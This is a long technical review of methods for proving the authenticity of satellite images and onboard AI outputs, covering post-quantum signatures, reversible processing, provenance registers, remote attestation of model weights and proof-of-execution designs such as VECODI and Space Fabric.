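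Those judgements predate a joint statement of 5 December in which Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies described no immediate threat to the public and withheld the details, including the names of the affected schemes. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told readers to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve schemes include ECDSA, which the test-ban stations' software supports.

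Nobody has publicly forged an RSA-4096 signature, and images signed with it remain much better protected than unsigned ones. But launching a satellite that could use only RSA for the next ten years would now be hard to justify.

### The withdrawal of HAWK

NIST has standardized post-quantum schemes, which are replacements designed to resist quantum computers, and is considering more. HAWK was one of the candidates. Its designers aimed for high efficiency, which would suit a small satellite with little power and a slow radio link. Confidence in a new scheme can change quickly, as it did with HAWK.

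HAWK's security depended on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a grid in disguised form, and anyone who can undo the disguise can sign. Doing so requires finding unusually short steps between points, which becomes exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would roughly halve the number of dimensions an attacker had to search, but they had not found one that worked against HAWK.

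Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the supervising researcher did not specialize in lattices. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a HAWK-512 key by solving short-vector problems in 257 dimensions.

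The effect depended on key size, according to figures in The Hacker News (2026). For HAWK-256, a small version meant for researchers to attack, the estimated work fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. A 96-core server should find a key in less than four hours. For HAWK-512, which is meant for real use, the estimate fell from 2^150 steps to 2^108, which is still far more than any computer can do.

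HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack. One of them, Léo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK was not completely broken. Larger keys would restore its security but make it too inefficient to compete. Ducas adds that a human researcher reached similar results later that week.

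Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the review process worked as intended. If a satellite had HAWK built permanently into its circuits, its signatures would still have been hard to forge, but with a much smaller safety margin and no way to enlarge the keys.

### Changing algorithms in orbit

The main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, also uses lattices. The CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, examined a new quantum attack on the type of lattice ML-DSA uses. The group found that the attack would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical, but expected it to improve. It advises organizations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and make each scheme quick to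 replace. The US National Security Agency also urges operators of sensitive systems to make their algorithms replaceable (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

A satellite can sign each image with two schemes, such as RSA-4096 and ML-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. An ML-DSA signature at the highest security level takes up 4,627 bytes, about nine times as much as an RSA-4096 signature. This is negligible beside a 1.3 GB scene, but larger than the 4 kB that Goudemant and colleagues estimated for a list of the ships in an average scene. A satellite that sends only lists could put many of them in a Merkle tree and sign the root once.

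Replacing an algorithm is harder. Crosby and Brenning use a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so operators could in principle send a new signature scheme by radio. They also suggest building the signing circuits permanently into the sensor's chip to save space and power. That would be a poor choice for a long mission because nobody could change the algorithm later.

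Attackers could also exploit the update channel. The signing device must accept new circuits only from the trusted organization, and it would normally confirm the source by checking a signature on the update. If that signature uses RSA, an attacker who breaks RSA can install any circuit. The update key therefore has to use a scheme that will stay secure at least as long as any the satellite may later adopt.

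The satellite also needs a new signing key, and users need a reason to trust that key. The device can generate a new key pair in orbit and sign the new public key with the old private key, but this works only while the old scheme is secure. After that, a forger could introduce a false key in the same way. A safer plan is to generate spare key pairs for a different scheme before launch, while inspectors still have access to the device, and publish the public keys.

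New keys do not protect images already in the archive, but the owner can protect them by publishing the hash of the latest image, for example in a newspaper, before anyone breaks the old signature scheme. Because each image contains the hash of the one before, the published hash depends on every earlier image. Someone who later breaks RSA could sign a false image dated 2027, but could not fit it into the chain without also breaking the hash function, which quantum computers threaten far less.

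Moving away from RSA also reopens the operator's concern about hidden messages, because ML-DSA allows many valid signatures for the same image.

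## How can a user check an image that was processed after capture?

A satellite's signature covers the raw frame, whichever signing algorithm it uses, but few customers receive that frame. The cells in a sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, so software multiplies each reading by one number (the gain) and adds another (the offset) to turn it into a physical measure of light. This calibration changes almost every value in the file. Map projection then shifts and blends pixels so that the image fits a map. Both steps are legitimate, but they change the hash, so the signature check fails just as it would if someone had erased a ship from the image.

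Whether a signature on the raw data still matches depends on which product the user has. *EO Data Provenance with KSI Blockchain* (Burzykowska, Iapaolo and colleagues, 2020) lists the processing levels for Europe's Sentinel satellites. Level 0 is unprocessed instrument data. Level 1A includes calibration values that have not yet been applied, so a signature on the readings could still match. Sentinel-2's Level 1C is a map-projected image, and Level 2 contains quantities calculated from Level 1, so a signature on the raw frame cannot match either.

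### Running the processing backwards

A user who can undo the processing can still use the original signature to check the image. In *A Step Toward Working with Untrusted Ground Stations*, Toomey and Crosby (2022) propose that the seller deliver the corrected image with the satellite's signature and a list of the processing steps and their settings. The user reverses the steps, last one first, and checks the result against the signature, so the seller does not have to deliver the raw image.

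Their example uses three readings.

- The satellite records 1, 2 and 3 and signs them.
- The ground station multiplies each reading by 10 and adds offsets of 5, 1 and 7, which gives 15, 21 and 37. The signature does not match these numbers.
- The user subtracts the offsets and divides by 10. This restores 1, 2 and 3, and the signature matches.

If a forger at the ground station changes 21 to 31, the user subtracts 1, divides by 10 and gets 3 instead of 2, so the check fails. But if the forger can also choose the offset, he can declare an offset of 11. Then 31 minus 11, divided by 10, is 2, and the check passes. If he could choose a different offset for every pixel, he could replace the whole image with another and still pass the check.

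The calibration values therefore have to be fixed and signed. Toomey and Crosby suggest that the satellite's operator sign them once and that users apply the same values to nearly every image from the instrument, because calibration seldom changes. A false offset would then brighten the same pixel in all of those images, so a fake ship added this way would be easy to notice because it would appear in the same place each time.

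This works well against a dishonest ground station but less well against a dishonest operator, who could sign a special set of values for one image. Operators could reduce that risk by publishing each set, with a date, before the satellite takes the images it applies to. Toomey and Crosby list settings from an untrusted party as an unsolved problem.

Rounding leaves a smaller gap. If the forger changes 21 to 23, the user's calculation gives 2.2, and software that rounds to the nearest whole reading restores 2, so the signature matches even though the image is wrong. The software can catch this by rejecting fractions, or the user can also repeat the calibration forwards, where 2 times 10 plus 1 gives 21 instead of 23. Toomey and Crosby's claim that their method allows the processor no leeway is true only with one of these checks. Such small changes matter because carefully chosen noise can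 make a model misread an image that looks normal to a person.

In a modest published test, Toomey and Crosby took a sample picture from the satellite company Planet Labs, treated it as raw data although Planet had already processed it, and simulated the calibration values. The corrected image failed the signature check and the restored one passed. A TIFF file can store the same picture in several byte layouts, each with a different hash, so they had to write the file with the same software before signing and after restoring.

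### Steps that nobody can undo

Besides calibration, a user can reverse lossless compression and remove added metadata. Toomey and Crosby also describe a way to handle dead pixels but did not test it. The satellite sets each dead pixel to zero before signing, the ground station fills it with the average of its neighbours, and the user sets it back to zero. A forger cannot pass off a working pixel as dead, because setting it to zero would make the image no longer match the signature. But the signature doesn't cover the value the ground station writes into a dead pixel, so the user should also recompute the average to check that value.

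Map projection is different because it destroys information. Suppose a pixel on the map falls halfway between readings of 2 and 4, and the software writes 3. Readings of 1 and 5 would also have given 3, so the user cannot work out which pair the satellite signed. Lossy compression and cropping also destroy information. A customer who buys one corner of a frame cannot rebuild the rest to check the signature, though they would not need to if the satellite signed its tiles in a Merkle tree. A list of ships from an onboard model loses the most information, because countless different scenes could produce the same list.

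A user who has the raw data can rerun the processing and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the image they received. This requires software that produces the same file, byte for byte, every time. Burzykowska and colleagues point out that a date written into the file, or tiny differences in how computers handle decimal fractions, is enough to change the hash. For users without the raw data, Toomey and Crosby hope for mathematical proofs that a computation ran correctly. The other methods in use or on trial all rely on someone's statement about how the image was processed, and they differ mainly in who makes that statement.

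### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of more than 300 organizations and individuals, publishes a standard for recording the history of an image. Each party that changes the image attaches a signed record called a Content Credential. The record contains a hash of the new version, a list of what the party did, and a link to the version it started from.

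A satellite that photographs a harbour would sign the raw frame. The ground station would check that signature, calibrate the image and sign a new record that names the raw frame as its parent. A mapping company would do the same after projecting the image. The user could then follow the records back and check each signer's certificate against a list of approved issuers.

According to C2PA (2025), a valid credential means that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer's certificate traces back to the approved list, but not that the record is true. A ground station could remove a ship while calibrating an image, declare only the calibration and sign the result, and every check would pass. Toomey and Crosby add that the standard relies on people to compare versions by eye. That can work for a news photograph, but satellite images often include infrared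 bands that people cannot see, and some vendors do not release the original.

The history can also have gaps. If somebody edits a picture without updating its record, a later party can attach a new credential, and the user then has to trust that party. A credential on a satellite image might begin at the sensor, the ground station or a sales office. The user has to look for the oldest signature, because no signature protects the image before that point.

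Some features suit satellite archives well. The record can sit in a separate file, which helps with formats that have no room for it, and a trusted timestamp keeps it valid after the signer's certificate expires. The open-source package trazaeo adapts the approach to satellite and climate data, with separate records for capture by the sensor, receipt at a ground station and later processing.

Very few images on the web carry content credentials so far. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, sampled 6,845 images in mid-2026 and found credentials on 15 (0.22%), according to its *C2PA content credentials*. This may be partly because many platforms strip the credentials when they resize an image.

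### Certifying the software

Testbed-20, the Open Geospatial Consortium's trial of data integrity methods, tried to guard against a dishonest processor by certifying the software. In the part run by Secure Dimensions, an inspector reviews a program's code and a trusted operator installs it. The program accepts only images with a valid certificate, issues a certificate for each image it produces and records the job in a permanent catalogue. Secure Dimensions demonstrated this with a program called "Trusted Teapot", which processed pictures of tea bags.

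A program that has passed inspection is much less likely to remove ships. But the user has to trust the inspector to be competent and the operator to keep running the version the inspector saw.

The design could appeal to commercial sellers because the holder of a certificate can prove a single fact from it, for example that an image covers a certain harbour, without revealing the full area that the satellite photographed.

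Another participant, the company Spacebel, issued signed credentials for entries in a satellite data catalogue. Some download links included a hash of the linked file, so a user could detect a substituted file. The credentials bore the names of real space agencies, but Spacebel's software simulated the agencies and omitted the accreditation that a working system would need.

Churchyard reports that all nine tests between the participants' systems succeeded, though Spacebel had to prepare special records for them. Secure Dimensions' system could read public keys in only one format, so it could check credentials issued in the name of Japan's space agency but not those in the name of ESA. It also could not handle the usual way of writing an image's outline on the map. Such problems are normal in new systems, but a user who buys from several vendors would run into them often.

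A parallel trial, described in Eberle's *OGC Testbed 20 GDC Provenance Demonstration Report*, recorded the software version, calculation, facility and time of each job, but did not use certificates. One participant ran out of time to add links to the source data. Such records help scientists repeat each other's work, but they are plain text, so without a signature anyone who can edit the image can also edit its history.

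### What Satellogic signs

Satellogic, which sells images from its own satellites, has signed every package it has delivered since 8 September 2025. Satellogic's *Digital Signature of Aleph Deliverables* explains the procedure. The company lists the SHA-256 hash of each file in the package and signs the list with a 4096-bit RSA key. The customer downloads the public key from Satellogic's website, checks the signature on the list and then checks each file against the list. The check is optional and takes two standard commands.

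The signature protects the package only after Satellogic creates it, including during years of storage at the customer's premises. If an intruder replaced an image in orbit, as in the OPS-SAT exercise, Satellogic would sign the replacement. The signature also does not establish when the satellite took the picture. For example, the sample package in the company's instructions contains an image labelled August 2024, a year before signing began.

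Satellogic also warns that the check ignores files that are not on the signed list. Someone with access to the customer's folder could add a false image, and the verification script would still report success. Software that opens every image in the folder would then load the false one, so customers should load only the files on the list. They should also keep a copy of the public key, since an attacker who took over the website could replace the key posted there.

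Signing on the ground has one advantage over signing in orbit. If RSA becomes unsafe, Satellogic can change its algorithm without reaching a satellite.

### The Copernicus register

Public data raises a different problem, because many organizations copy and reprocess the same files. Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, gives away images from its Sentinel satellites, and in 2020 it was producing about 20,000 products a day. Each package then came with an MD5 hash. Burzykowska and colleagues considered this old hash function suitable only for detecting accidental damage soon after a transfer.

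Copernicus now has a central register of what happens to its products. ESA's *Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem Traceability Service Interface Control Document* (2024) describes a signed entry, or trace, for each time an authorized organization creates, copies or deletes a product or declares it obsolete. The trace includes a 256-bit hash made with BLAKE3, which ESA chose because it is much faster than the SHA family. Anyone can look up a product by name or hash without an account. A user who has downloaded a Sentinel-2 image from a university's server can compute its hash and check whether it matches the one Copernicus registered.

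A product's trace can also name the products it was made from. If engineers discover a calibration error in a Level 1 image, they can mark it obsolete and find the registered Level 2 products that depend on it. This is probably the register's most useful feature for dealing with honest mistakes. The link is weaker evidence against a dishonest producer, because it is only the producer's statement that the Level 2 product came from that Level 1 image.

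The main hash covers the whole package, including the metadata that gives the time and place, so a user who downloads only part of the package needs separate hashes to check it. ESA recommends registering these for the main image data but generally not for metadata, although its list for Sentinel-2 includes the main metadata files. Without a registered hash for the metadata, a user with a single band can confirm the pixels but not the date.

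A forged trace can also pass the signature check. A user who follows the instructions for *trace-cli*, the Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem's tool for checking traces, takes the public key from the trace itself. A forger could therefore send a customer a false image with a false trace and a certificate they made themselves. To rule this out, the user has to confirm that the certificate belongs to Copernicus or fetch the trace directly from the register.

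The record starts when a producer on the ground creates the product. If someone replaces the data on the radio link before then, the false image still gets a genuine trace. The register records deletions only of archive copies, so it doesn't include images that onboard software discarded in orbit.

### Hash-based ledgers

A central register also requires users to trust whoever runs it and protects its keys. The Estonian company Guardtime offers an alternative that does not depend on a long-lived private key. At short intervals, its service combines the hashes customers have submitted into a Merkle tree and keeps the root. From time to time it publishes a value that depends on all the earlier roots, for example in a newspaper. The same precaution can protect a satellite's old signatures.

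Burzykowska and colleagues describe a pilot that ESA ran with Guardtime, using simulated ground stations and processing centres. The pilot recorded a hash of each image and a hash of the program and settings that produced it. Users could check a product offline. The software compared the product's stated production time with the time in the ledger and warned the user if an earlier version was missing. CEOS's *Provenance using KSI Blockchain Pilot project* (2021) describes plans for a second demonstration in ESA's long-term archive.

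The ledger is strong evidence that a file existed at a certain time and has not changed since, but not that the file came from a satellite. In the pilot, organizations logged in with a username and password to submit hashes, so a convincing fake submitted at the right moment would have received a perfect record.

ESA has continued to fund this approach, but most of the projects are at an early stage. SITH (Satellite Image Authenticity) would use hash-based signatures, record each processing step, and rate every supplier based on background checks and certifications. The rating may help a buyer choose a supplier, but it is of little use for checking any one image. As of 7 March 2025, ESA's *SITH* listed user requirements, draft screen designs and a software environment ready for development, but no working service.

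Guardtime's newer project, Trace4EO, began in June 2025. In *Trace4EO*, Grzybowski, Lõhmus and colleagues plan to use certificates that expire soon after each signature, instead of a long-lived key, and to enter every signature in a public log. A stolen key would then be useless almost immediately. Their promise of "mathematically provable" insights is too strong, because the hashes can prove that nobody changed the inputs after they were recorded, but not that a model interpreted them correctly. In October 2025, the team announced that it had settled the requirements and was ready to start building (Trace4EO, 2025).

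By January 2026, ESA's *HeManEO* project had finished its main development phase and was preparing to sell flood and fire maps with an authenticated processing history.

ESA is also paying for an 18-month project, led by Telespazio UK, that aims to develop a common method for companies to certify that nobody has interfered with their processing chains (Telespazio UK, 2025). The project started in September 2025, and the team was still inviting companies to contribute to the method when Tourret presented the project in April 2026 (Tourret, 2026, *Advancing Earth Observation Veracity*).

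### Similarity hashes

Another option is to replace the ordinary hash with a similarity hash, which stays nearly the same after small changes to the image. If a satellite signed this hash at capture, a user could still check the image against it after calibration and perhaps even after map projection.

A very simple perceptual hash divides the image into blocks and records 0 for each block darker than average and 1 for each brighter one. Suppose four blocks have brightness 10, 20, 60 and 70. The average is 40, so the hash is 0011. If calibration adds 5 to every block, the average rises to 45 and the hash stays the same. But the hash also stays the same if a forger paints out a bright ship and the third block falls from 60 to 55.

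Using more and smaller blocks would catch the missing ship, but it would also reject more legitimate corrections. Real similarity hashes are much more sophisticated but face the same trade-off, since a ship may occupy only a few pixels and calibration changes nearly every pixel in the image. A forger who knows the hash function can also keep adjusting a false image until its hash matches the original's. Toomey and Crosby rejected these hashes because they tolerate too many kinds of change to give a strong guarantee.

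Similarity hashes are more useful for searching. When a platform has stripped a picture's credential, one can help find the original record in a database. C2PA allows this but recommends that a person review the match.

### Where each protection starts

Inverse processing is the only one of these methods that lets a user check the processor's work against what the sensor recorded. It needs a signature from the satellite, which the sellers and archives described here do not supply. It also works only up to map projection.

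| Method | Where protection starts | Whom the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse processing | At the sensor | The makers of the signing device, and whoever sets the calibration values |
| Content Credentials | At the oldest signature, which may be anywhere from the sensor to the sales office | Every party that signed a step, and everyone who handled the image before the first signature |
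| Testbed-20 software certificates | When the data provider issues the first certificate | The provider, the code inspector and the operator of the software |
| Satellogic's signature | When Satellogic packages the image for delivery | Satellogic, for everything before that |
| Copernicus register | When a producer on the ground registers the product | The producer and the register's operator |
| Hash-based ledger | When someone submits the hash | Whoever submitted it |
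| Similarity hash | When someone signs the hash | The signer, and whoever decided how much change to tolerate |

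## How can a satellite prove which software and AI model it ran?

A user who receives only a list of ships cannot reverse the processing that produced it, so they need evidence about the program that made the list, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned during training). Remote attestation supplies part of that evidence. A chip on the satellite signs a report of the loaded software, and the user compares the report with the software the operator promised.

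A modified detector could report the hash of the original. To prevent this, each program checks the next one before starting it, beginning with code that nobody can change.

### Secure boot

When a satellite's computer powers on, it runs a small program that the manufacturer built permanently into the chip. That program loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system, which loads the applications. In secure boot, each program checks a digital signature on the next and starts it only if the signature is valid.

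*AegisSat* (Li, Novruzov and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on reconfigurable chips, which many space AI projects use. Engineers burn the hash of a public key into write-once fuses, so nobody can later substitute another key. The chip rejects a bootloader signed with the wrong key and can fall back on a "golden image", a pre-tested version stored in read-only memory.

Secure boot prevents outsiders from loading their own software, but the operator holds the private key and can sign anything. An operator that wanted to hide certain ships could sign a detector that leaves them out, and the satellite would start it normally. To discover this, the user needs a record of what the satellite loaded.

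### Measured boot and the signed report

In measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it. It sends the hash, called a measurement, to a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and records what the computer has loaded. *Space Fabric* (Rezabek, Malkhi and Yahalom, 2026), a design from the startup SpaceComputer, explains that the TPM holds this record in registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. For each new program, the TPM appends the new measurement to the register's old value, hashes the result and stores that hash in the register.

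As a simplified example, suppose the register starts at 0. For each new measurement, the TPM multiplies the register's value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The bootloader's measurement is 12, the operating system's is 30 and the ship detector's is 45.

- After the bootloader, the register holds 12.
- After the operating system, it holds 14, because 12 × 7 + 30 = 114.
- After the detector, it holds 43, because 14 × 7 + 45 = 143.

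A user who knows the three measurements expects 43. If someone alters the operating system so that its measurement is 31, the register ends at 50. The altered system cannot prevent this, because the bootloader recorded the system's measurement before starting it. The system can send false measurements of the programs it loads next, but with a real hash function it cannot find any that produce the expected value.

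To request a report, the user sends the satellite a random number. The TPM signs this number together with the register values, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The user checks that the signature came from that satellite's TPM, that the random number is the one just sent, and that the registers match known good values.

If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, the user can read the code and calculate the expected hash independently. If the operator publishes only a hash, a match shows that the satellite loaded the declared software, but the user does not know what that software does.

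### Including the AI model

A detector often consists of a general program and a separate file of weights, so measuring only the program leaves the model out of the report.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use this gap to protect trade secrets. They run an AI agent in Amazon's cloud behind a guardrail, a public program that screens the agent's answers. The signed report covers the guardrail but not the agent, which the developer loads afterwards. On a satellite, the same arrangement would let an operator replace the ship detector's weights without changing the report.

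The measured program can also hash the model's weights before loading them and add that hash to the report. It should do the same with the settings. A detector typically gives each possible ship a score and lists those above a threshold, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 could remove faint ships from the list without any change to the weights. On a reconfigurable chip, engineers can build the model into the file that configures the circuits, so that one hash covers the circuits and any weights inside them.

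An operator who wants to keep the weights secret can publish a hash of them. The user can then confirm that the same model produced every list, but this check would not reveal whether the model was poisoned.

### Sending a new model to orbit

Operators may replace a model many times during a mission. In Li and colleagues' design, each update carries a signature, a sequence number and a timestamp. The satellite stores the update in protected memory, checks it and tests it on inputs with known answers before using it. It also compares version numbers to stop an attacker from reinstalling an old model that has a genuine signature but a known flaw. If the new version makes the system unstable, a timer restarts the satellite from the golden image.

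The golden image is exempt from the rule against old versions. If engineers discover a flaw in it after launch, an attacker who can make the current version crash may be able to bring the flawed image back. A signed report would at least show the change. But the report would also change after every legitimate update, so the operator has to publish the new known good values promptly, or users can't tell an update from an intrusion.

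Li and colleagues tested part of their design on a ZCU102, a development board whose chip combines ordinary processors with reconfigurable circuits. The program that checked updates ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine's software. Another program on the same board stood in for the ground station. It encrypted each new circuit and passed it to the trusted program, which decrypted and verified it, then had it installed. Over 25 trials each, installation averaged 495 ms for a tiny neural network and 528 ms for a circuit that shifts bits.

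Half a second is short compared with the several minutes a satellite spends in view of a ground station. But the network processed a grid of only 6 by 6 values, and the paper reports no attempt to install a tampered update. Li and colleagues also leave for future work a way for a satellite to keep attesting its own circuits in orbit. Their work still fills a gap, because they found that none of about 40 earlier projects that ran AI on such chips for space applications dealt systematically with the security of the platform.

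### Changes after loading

A signed report describes software as it was when the satellite loaded it. If radiation later flips a bit in the model's weights, or an intruder exploits a bug in the running detector, the registers keep their old values and a new report still looks correct. AegisSat is vulnerable to this because it checks updates inside the TEE but runs the AI model outside it, alongside ordinary software.

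One approach is to monitor the main computer from a separate device. Bousquet tested this idea at the Stratosphere Laboratory of the Czech Technical University on a Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap computer that stood in for a small satellite's limited hardware (*Security of an In-orbit Satellite*, 2026).

- Bousquet compared hash functions by their effect on processing time, memory, temperature and the storage card, and chose a compact software library called wolfSSL.
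- Software on the main computer hashed and signed camera data. It could detect changes, but malware on the same computer could interfere with the checks.
- A TPM attached to the camera signed each image before the main computer received it. This resembles Crosby and Brenning's signing device but uses inexpensive, widely available parts.
- A separate "log box" with its own TPM hashed the satellite's files at intervals, compared them with known good hashes and recorded the results in a hash chain.

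The log box can catch malware that changes stored files. Malware that exists only in working memory, or that restores the files before the next inspection, could go undetected. If the log box can read the files only through the main computer, malware there could also supply clean copies.

Bousquet makes the chain harder to rewrite by requiring proof of work, a puzzle that takes many attempts to solve, for each new entry. An attacker limited to the satellite's slow processor would need a long time to rebuild the chain, but one with a fast computer on the ground could solve the puzzles there and upload the answers. Meanwhile, the satellite has to use scarce power on every legitimate entry. Publishing the latest hash, as with an image archive, would protect the earlier entries and use much less power.

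### Proof of execution

Proof of execution shows that a particular list came from a particular run of the detector, which neither a boot report nor a file check can show. Trusted code supervises the run and signs the result. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI models on microcontrollers, the small processors found in sensors and appliances.

- The user sends a signed request with a higher number than any earlier request, so nobody can reuse an old one.
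- Trusted code in the TEE checks the request, blocks interruptions by other software and unlocks the memory that holds the program and the model.
- The program reads the sensor, runs the model and returns a result.
- The trusted code locks the memory again and signs a record of the program, the model's identifier, the request number and the result.

Other software cannot alter the program or the model between runs without detection. If the chip restarts during a run, it produces no proof.

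The model runs outside the TEE, which keeps the trusted code small. Kiri and colleagues needed 1,523 lines of trusted code, whereas putting the whole AI program inside the TEE would have required 34,865. A bug in the AI program can still make the result wrong, but it does not give an attacker access to the signing key.

They tested the system on a board with 64 KB of memory reserved for the TEE, too little for their 76 KB image-recognition model. A run took 1,162 ms, including only 0.83 ms for the protection. Signing the proof added another 230 ms, though any device that authenticates its results has to sign them somehow. The chip also blocked every attack the researchers tried, one of each kind, including reading the protected model, replaying an old request and forging the identifier that links a request to a model.

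Jin and colleagues' cloud system does something similar on larger computers. The measured program hashes each question and answer, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) includes that hash in its signed report. The researchers altered the program in 10 trials, the report in 100 and the answer in 100, and the checks caught every change. A report took about 98 ms to produce and 5 ms to verify. Running in the TEE made tasks 25% to 38% slower.

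### Adapting the proof to a satellite

VECODI leaves the camera image out of its signed record because the image may contain private information. A satellite user, however, would want a proof that links the list of ships to a particular image. The detector could provide this by including the image's hash in its result. If a device beside the sensor had signed the raw frame, the detector could check that signature too. The user could then confirm which model produced the list and which camera took the image, without receiving the image.

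The proof does not show where the images came from unless the camera signs them. In VECODI's demonstration, for example, images reached the chip through a serial cable. The proof shows that the program read the data from the cable, but not that a camera sent it.

The method also needs work before it can run a satellite's usual models. A microcontroller that blocks interruptions for more than a second cannot do anything else in that time, so it should not also steer the spacecraft. Satellites such as CogniSAT-6 run their models on a separate AI processor. If the trusted code supervises only the main chip, a fault or an intruder in the AI processor could change the result before the main chip signs it.

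### Is the computer really in orbit?

A valid proof shows which chip signed it but not where that chip is. As with Crosby and Brenning's signing device, a dishonest operator could keep the chip on the ground and send users false results with valid proofs.

Space Fabric is SpaceComputer's attempt to rule this out. Rezabek, Malkhi and Yahalom work for the company and have a commercial interest in the design, but they describe its limits in unusual detail. They built a prototype on the ground from a computer the size of a USB stick, two security chips and a Raspberry Pi 5, which acts as the satellite's untrusted computer. Their timings for orbit are estimates.

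The system does not appear to have flown yet. As of April 2026, the company planned to launch it that October, according to New Space Economy. Payload's *SpaceComputer and Spacemanic Partner on Security Demo Mission* describes a 2027 demonstration on a satellite from Spacemanic.

### Keys made after launch

Most commercial TEEs derive their signing keys from a secret placed in the chip at the factory, so the user has to trust the manufacturer to protect that secret or erase its own copy. Space Fabric's security chips instead generate their signing keys when the computer first starts in orbit, and never release the private keys. Before launch, users receive only public information, such as serial numbers and hashes of the chips' settings. The startup software also checks that nobody has already created keys in the chips.

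This is an improvement because a thief who copies everything before launch does not get the signing keys. But the paper's statement that there are "no secrets existing on Earth at any point" seems too strong. Serial numbers are public and anyone can repeat them, so the registered chips need another way to show that the new keys are theirs. One chip signs a description of its keys, and the other relies on a certificate issued before launch. Both methods appear to depend on a secret the chip already had when it left the factory.

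The two security chips come from different manufacturers. NXP keeps the design of its SE050 secret, but an outside laboratory has certified it. Tropic Square publishes the design of its TROPIC01, so anyone can examine it. *SpaceComputer integrates TROPIC01* (Rezabek, 2026) announced in July that Tropic Square is also a business partner. Both chips have to sign each report, so a manufacturer with a secret way into its own chip could not forge a report alone.

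The paper's claim that an attacker would have to compromise both manufacturers' products to forge a report is doubtful, because both chips sign whatever the main processor sends them. An attacker who controls the software that measures the detector can send the same false measurement to both chips, and both will sign it. The main processor also comes from NXP. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that any weakness in the measuring software would undermine the guarantees, and they recommend a mathematical proof that the most important part of that software is correct.

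If one chip fails, users may choose to accept reports signed by the other alone. But an attacker who has broken into one chip could then disable the other and pretend that radiation had destroyed it.

### Endorsement by ground stations

Space Fabric uses a group of ground stations to establish where the new keys are. The satellite exchanges three messages with each station as it passes over.

- The station sends a signed greeting that contains a random number.
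- The satellite's TEE returns its new public keys, the signed random number and a signed report of its software.
- The station checks the reply, then signs the public keys together with the time.

Once the TEE collects enough of these endorsements, it combines them into a certificate. Users can check the certificate themselves and then accept later reports signed with the same keys.

The number of endorsements Space Fabric requires depends on how many stations an attacker might influence. Suppose two stations are dishonest, and the attacker can also hijack the radio links of two honest stations at a time. Toward the end of one hijack, the attacker can collect two endorsements for a computer on the ground, then switch to two other honest stations and collect two more. The dishonest stations supply another two, for a total of six false endorsements. Space Fabric therefore requires seven, so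 that at least one comes from an honest station whose link was not hijacked. In general, with *d* dishonest stations and *h* links hijacked at once, it requires *d* + 2*h* + 1.

Rezabek and colleagues estimate that a satellite at 500 km would need four to seven orbits, or 6 to 11 hours, to collect seven endorsements from a sparse network of 8 to 12 stations. Each exchange takes well under a second and uses about 1.9 kB of data, so the satellite is waiting for the next station for nearly all of that time. In a network of eight, two dishonest stations could also block a certificate by refusing to endorse anything, because only six stations would remain and seven endorsements are needed.

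The calculation assumes that anyone who hijacks a link must stay on it for a minimum time before moving to another. All the endorsements must fall within a window of that length, which the paper sets at 12 hours to give the satellite time to reach enough stations. The paper justifies the assumption by arguing that radio equipment on the ground cannot move between stations as fast as the satellite does. But an attacker with equipment waiting near several stations would not need to move it, and one who had broken into the stations' networks could switch between them in seconds. Such an attacker could obtain a false certificate by hijacking seven links for ten minutes each over a day's passes.

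### What the protocol cannot guarantee

Rezabek and colleagues identify four situations in which no protocol of this kind can give a full guarantee.

| What an attacker controls | What becomes impossible to guarantee | What Space Fabric relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the satellite outside the TEE | That the TEE can communicate with the ground | A counter whose gaps reveal blocked messages afterwards |
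| A relay between the satellite and a computer on the ground | That a reply came from orbit | Chips that the operator registered before launch |
| The radio links of all the ground stations | That the real satellite gets a certificate and a copy on the ground does not | A limit on how many links an attacker can hijack |
| All the data that the TEE receives | That the TEE knows where a ground station is | The stations' keys and the required number of endorsements |

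The relay is the most serious of these problems for a user who distrusts the operator. The operator could register a device, keep it in a laboratory and launch a satellite that only forwards messages. Each ground station would then receive a valid answer from the right part of the sky and endorse the keys.

To exclude this relay, the formal argument assumes that a message cannot travel from the satellite to the ground and back during a contact. This is unrealistic because a contact lasts five to ten minutes and the round trip takes only milliseconds. Rezabek and colleagues consider a timed challenge like Crosby and Brenning's impractical over satellite links. Their chips would certainly make such a challenge difficult, because one signature takes an estimated 50 to 100 ms, a range wide enough to hide the relay's delay.

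The practical defence is therefore the register of serial numbers. It works against an outsider who builds a copy of the satellite's computer, because the copy contains different chips. The operator in the example can still get past it by signing with the registered chip somewhere other than on the satellite, so someone has to confirm that the registered device is the one on the rocket.

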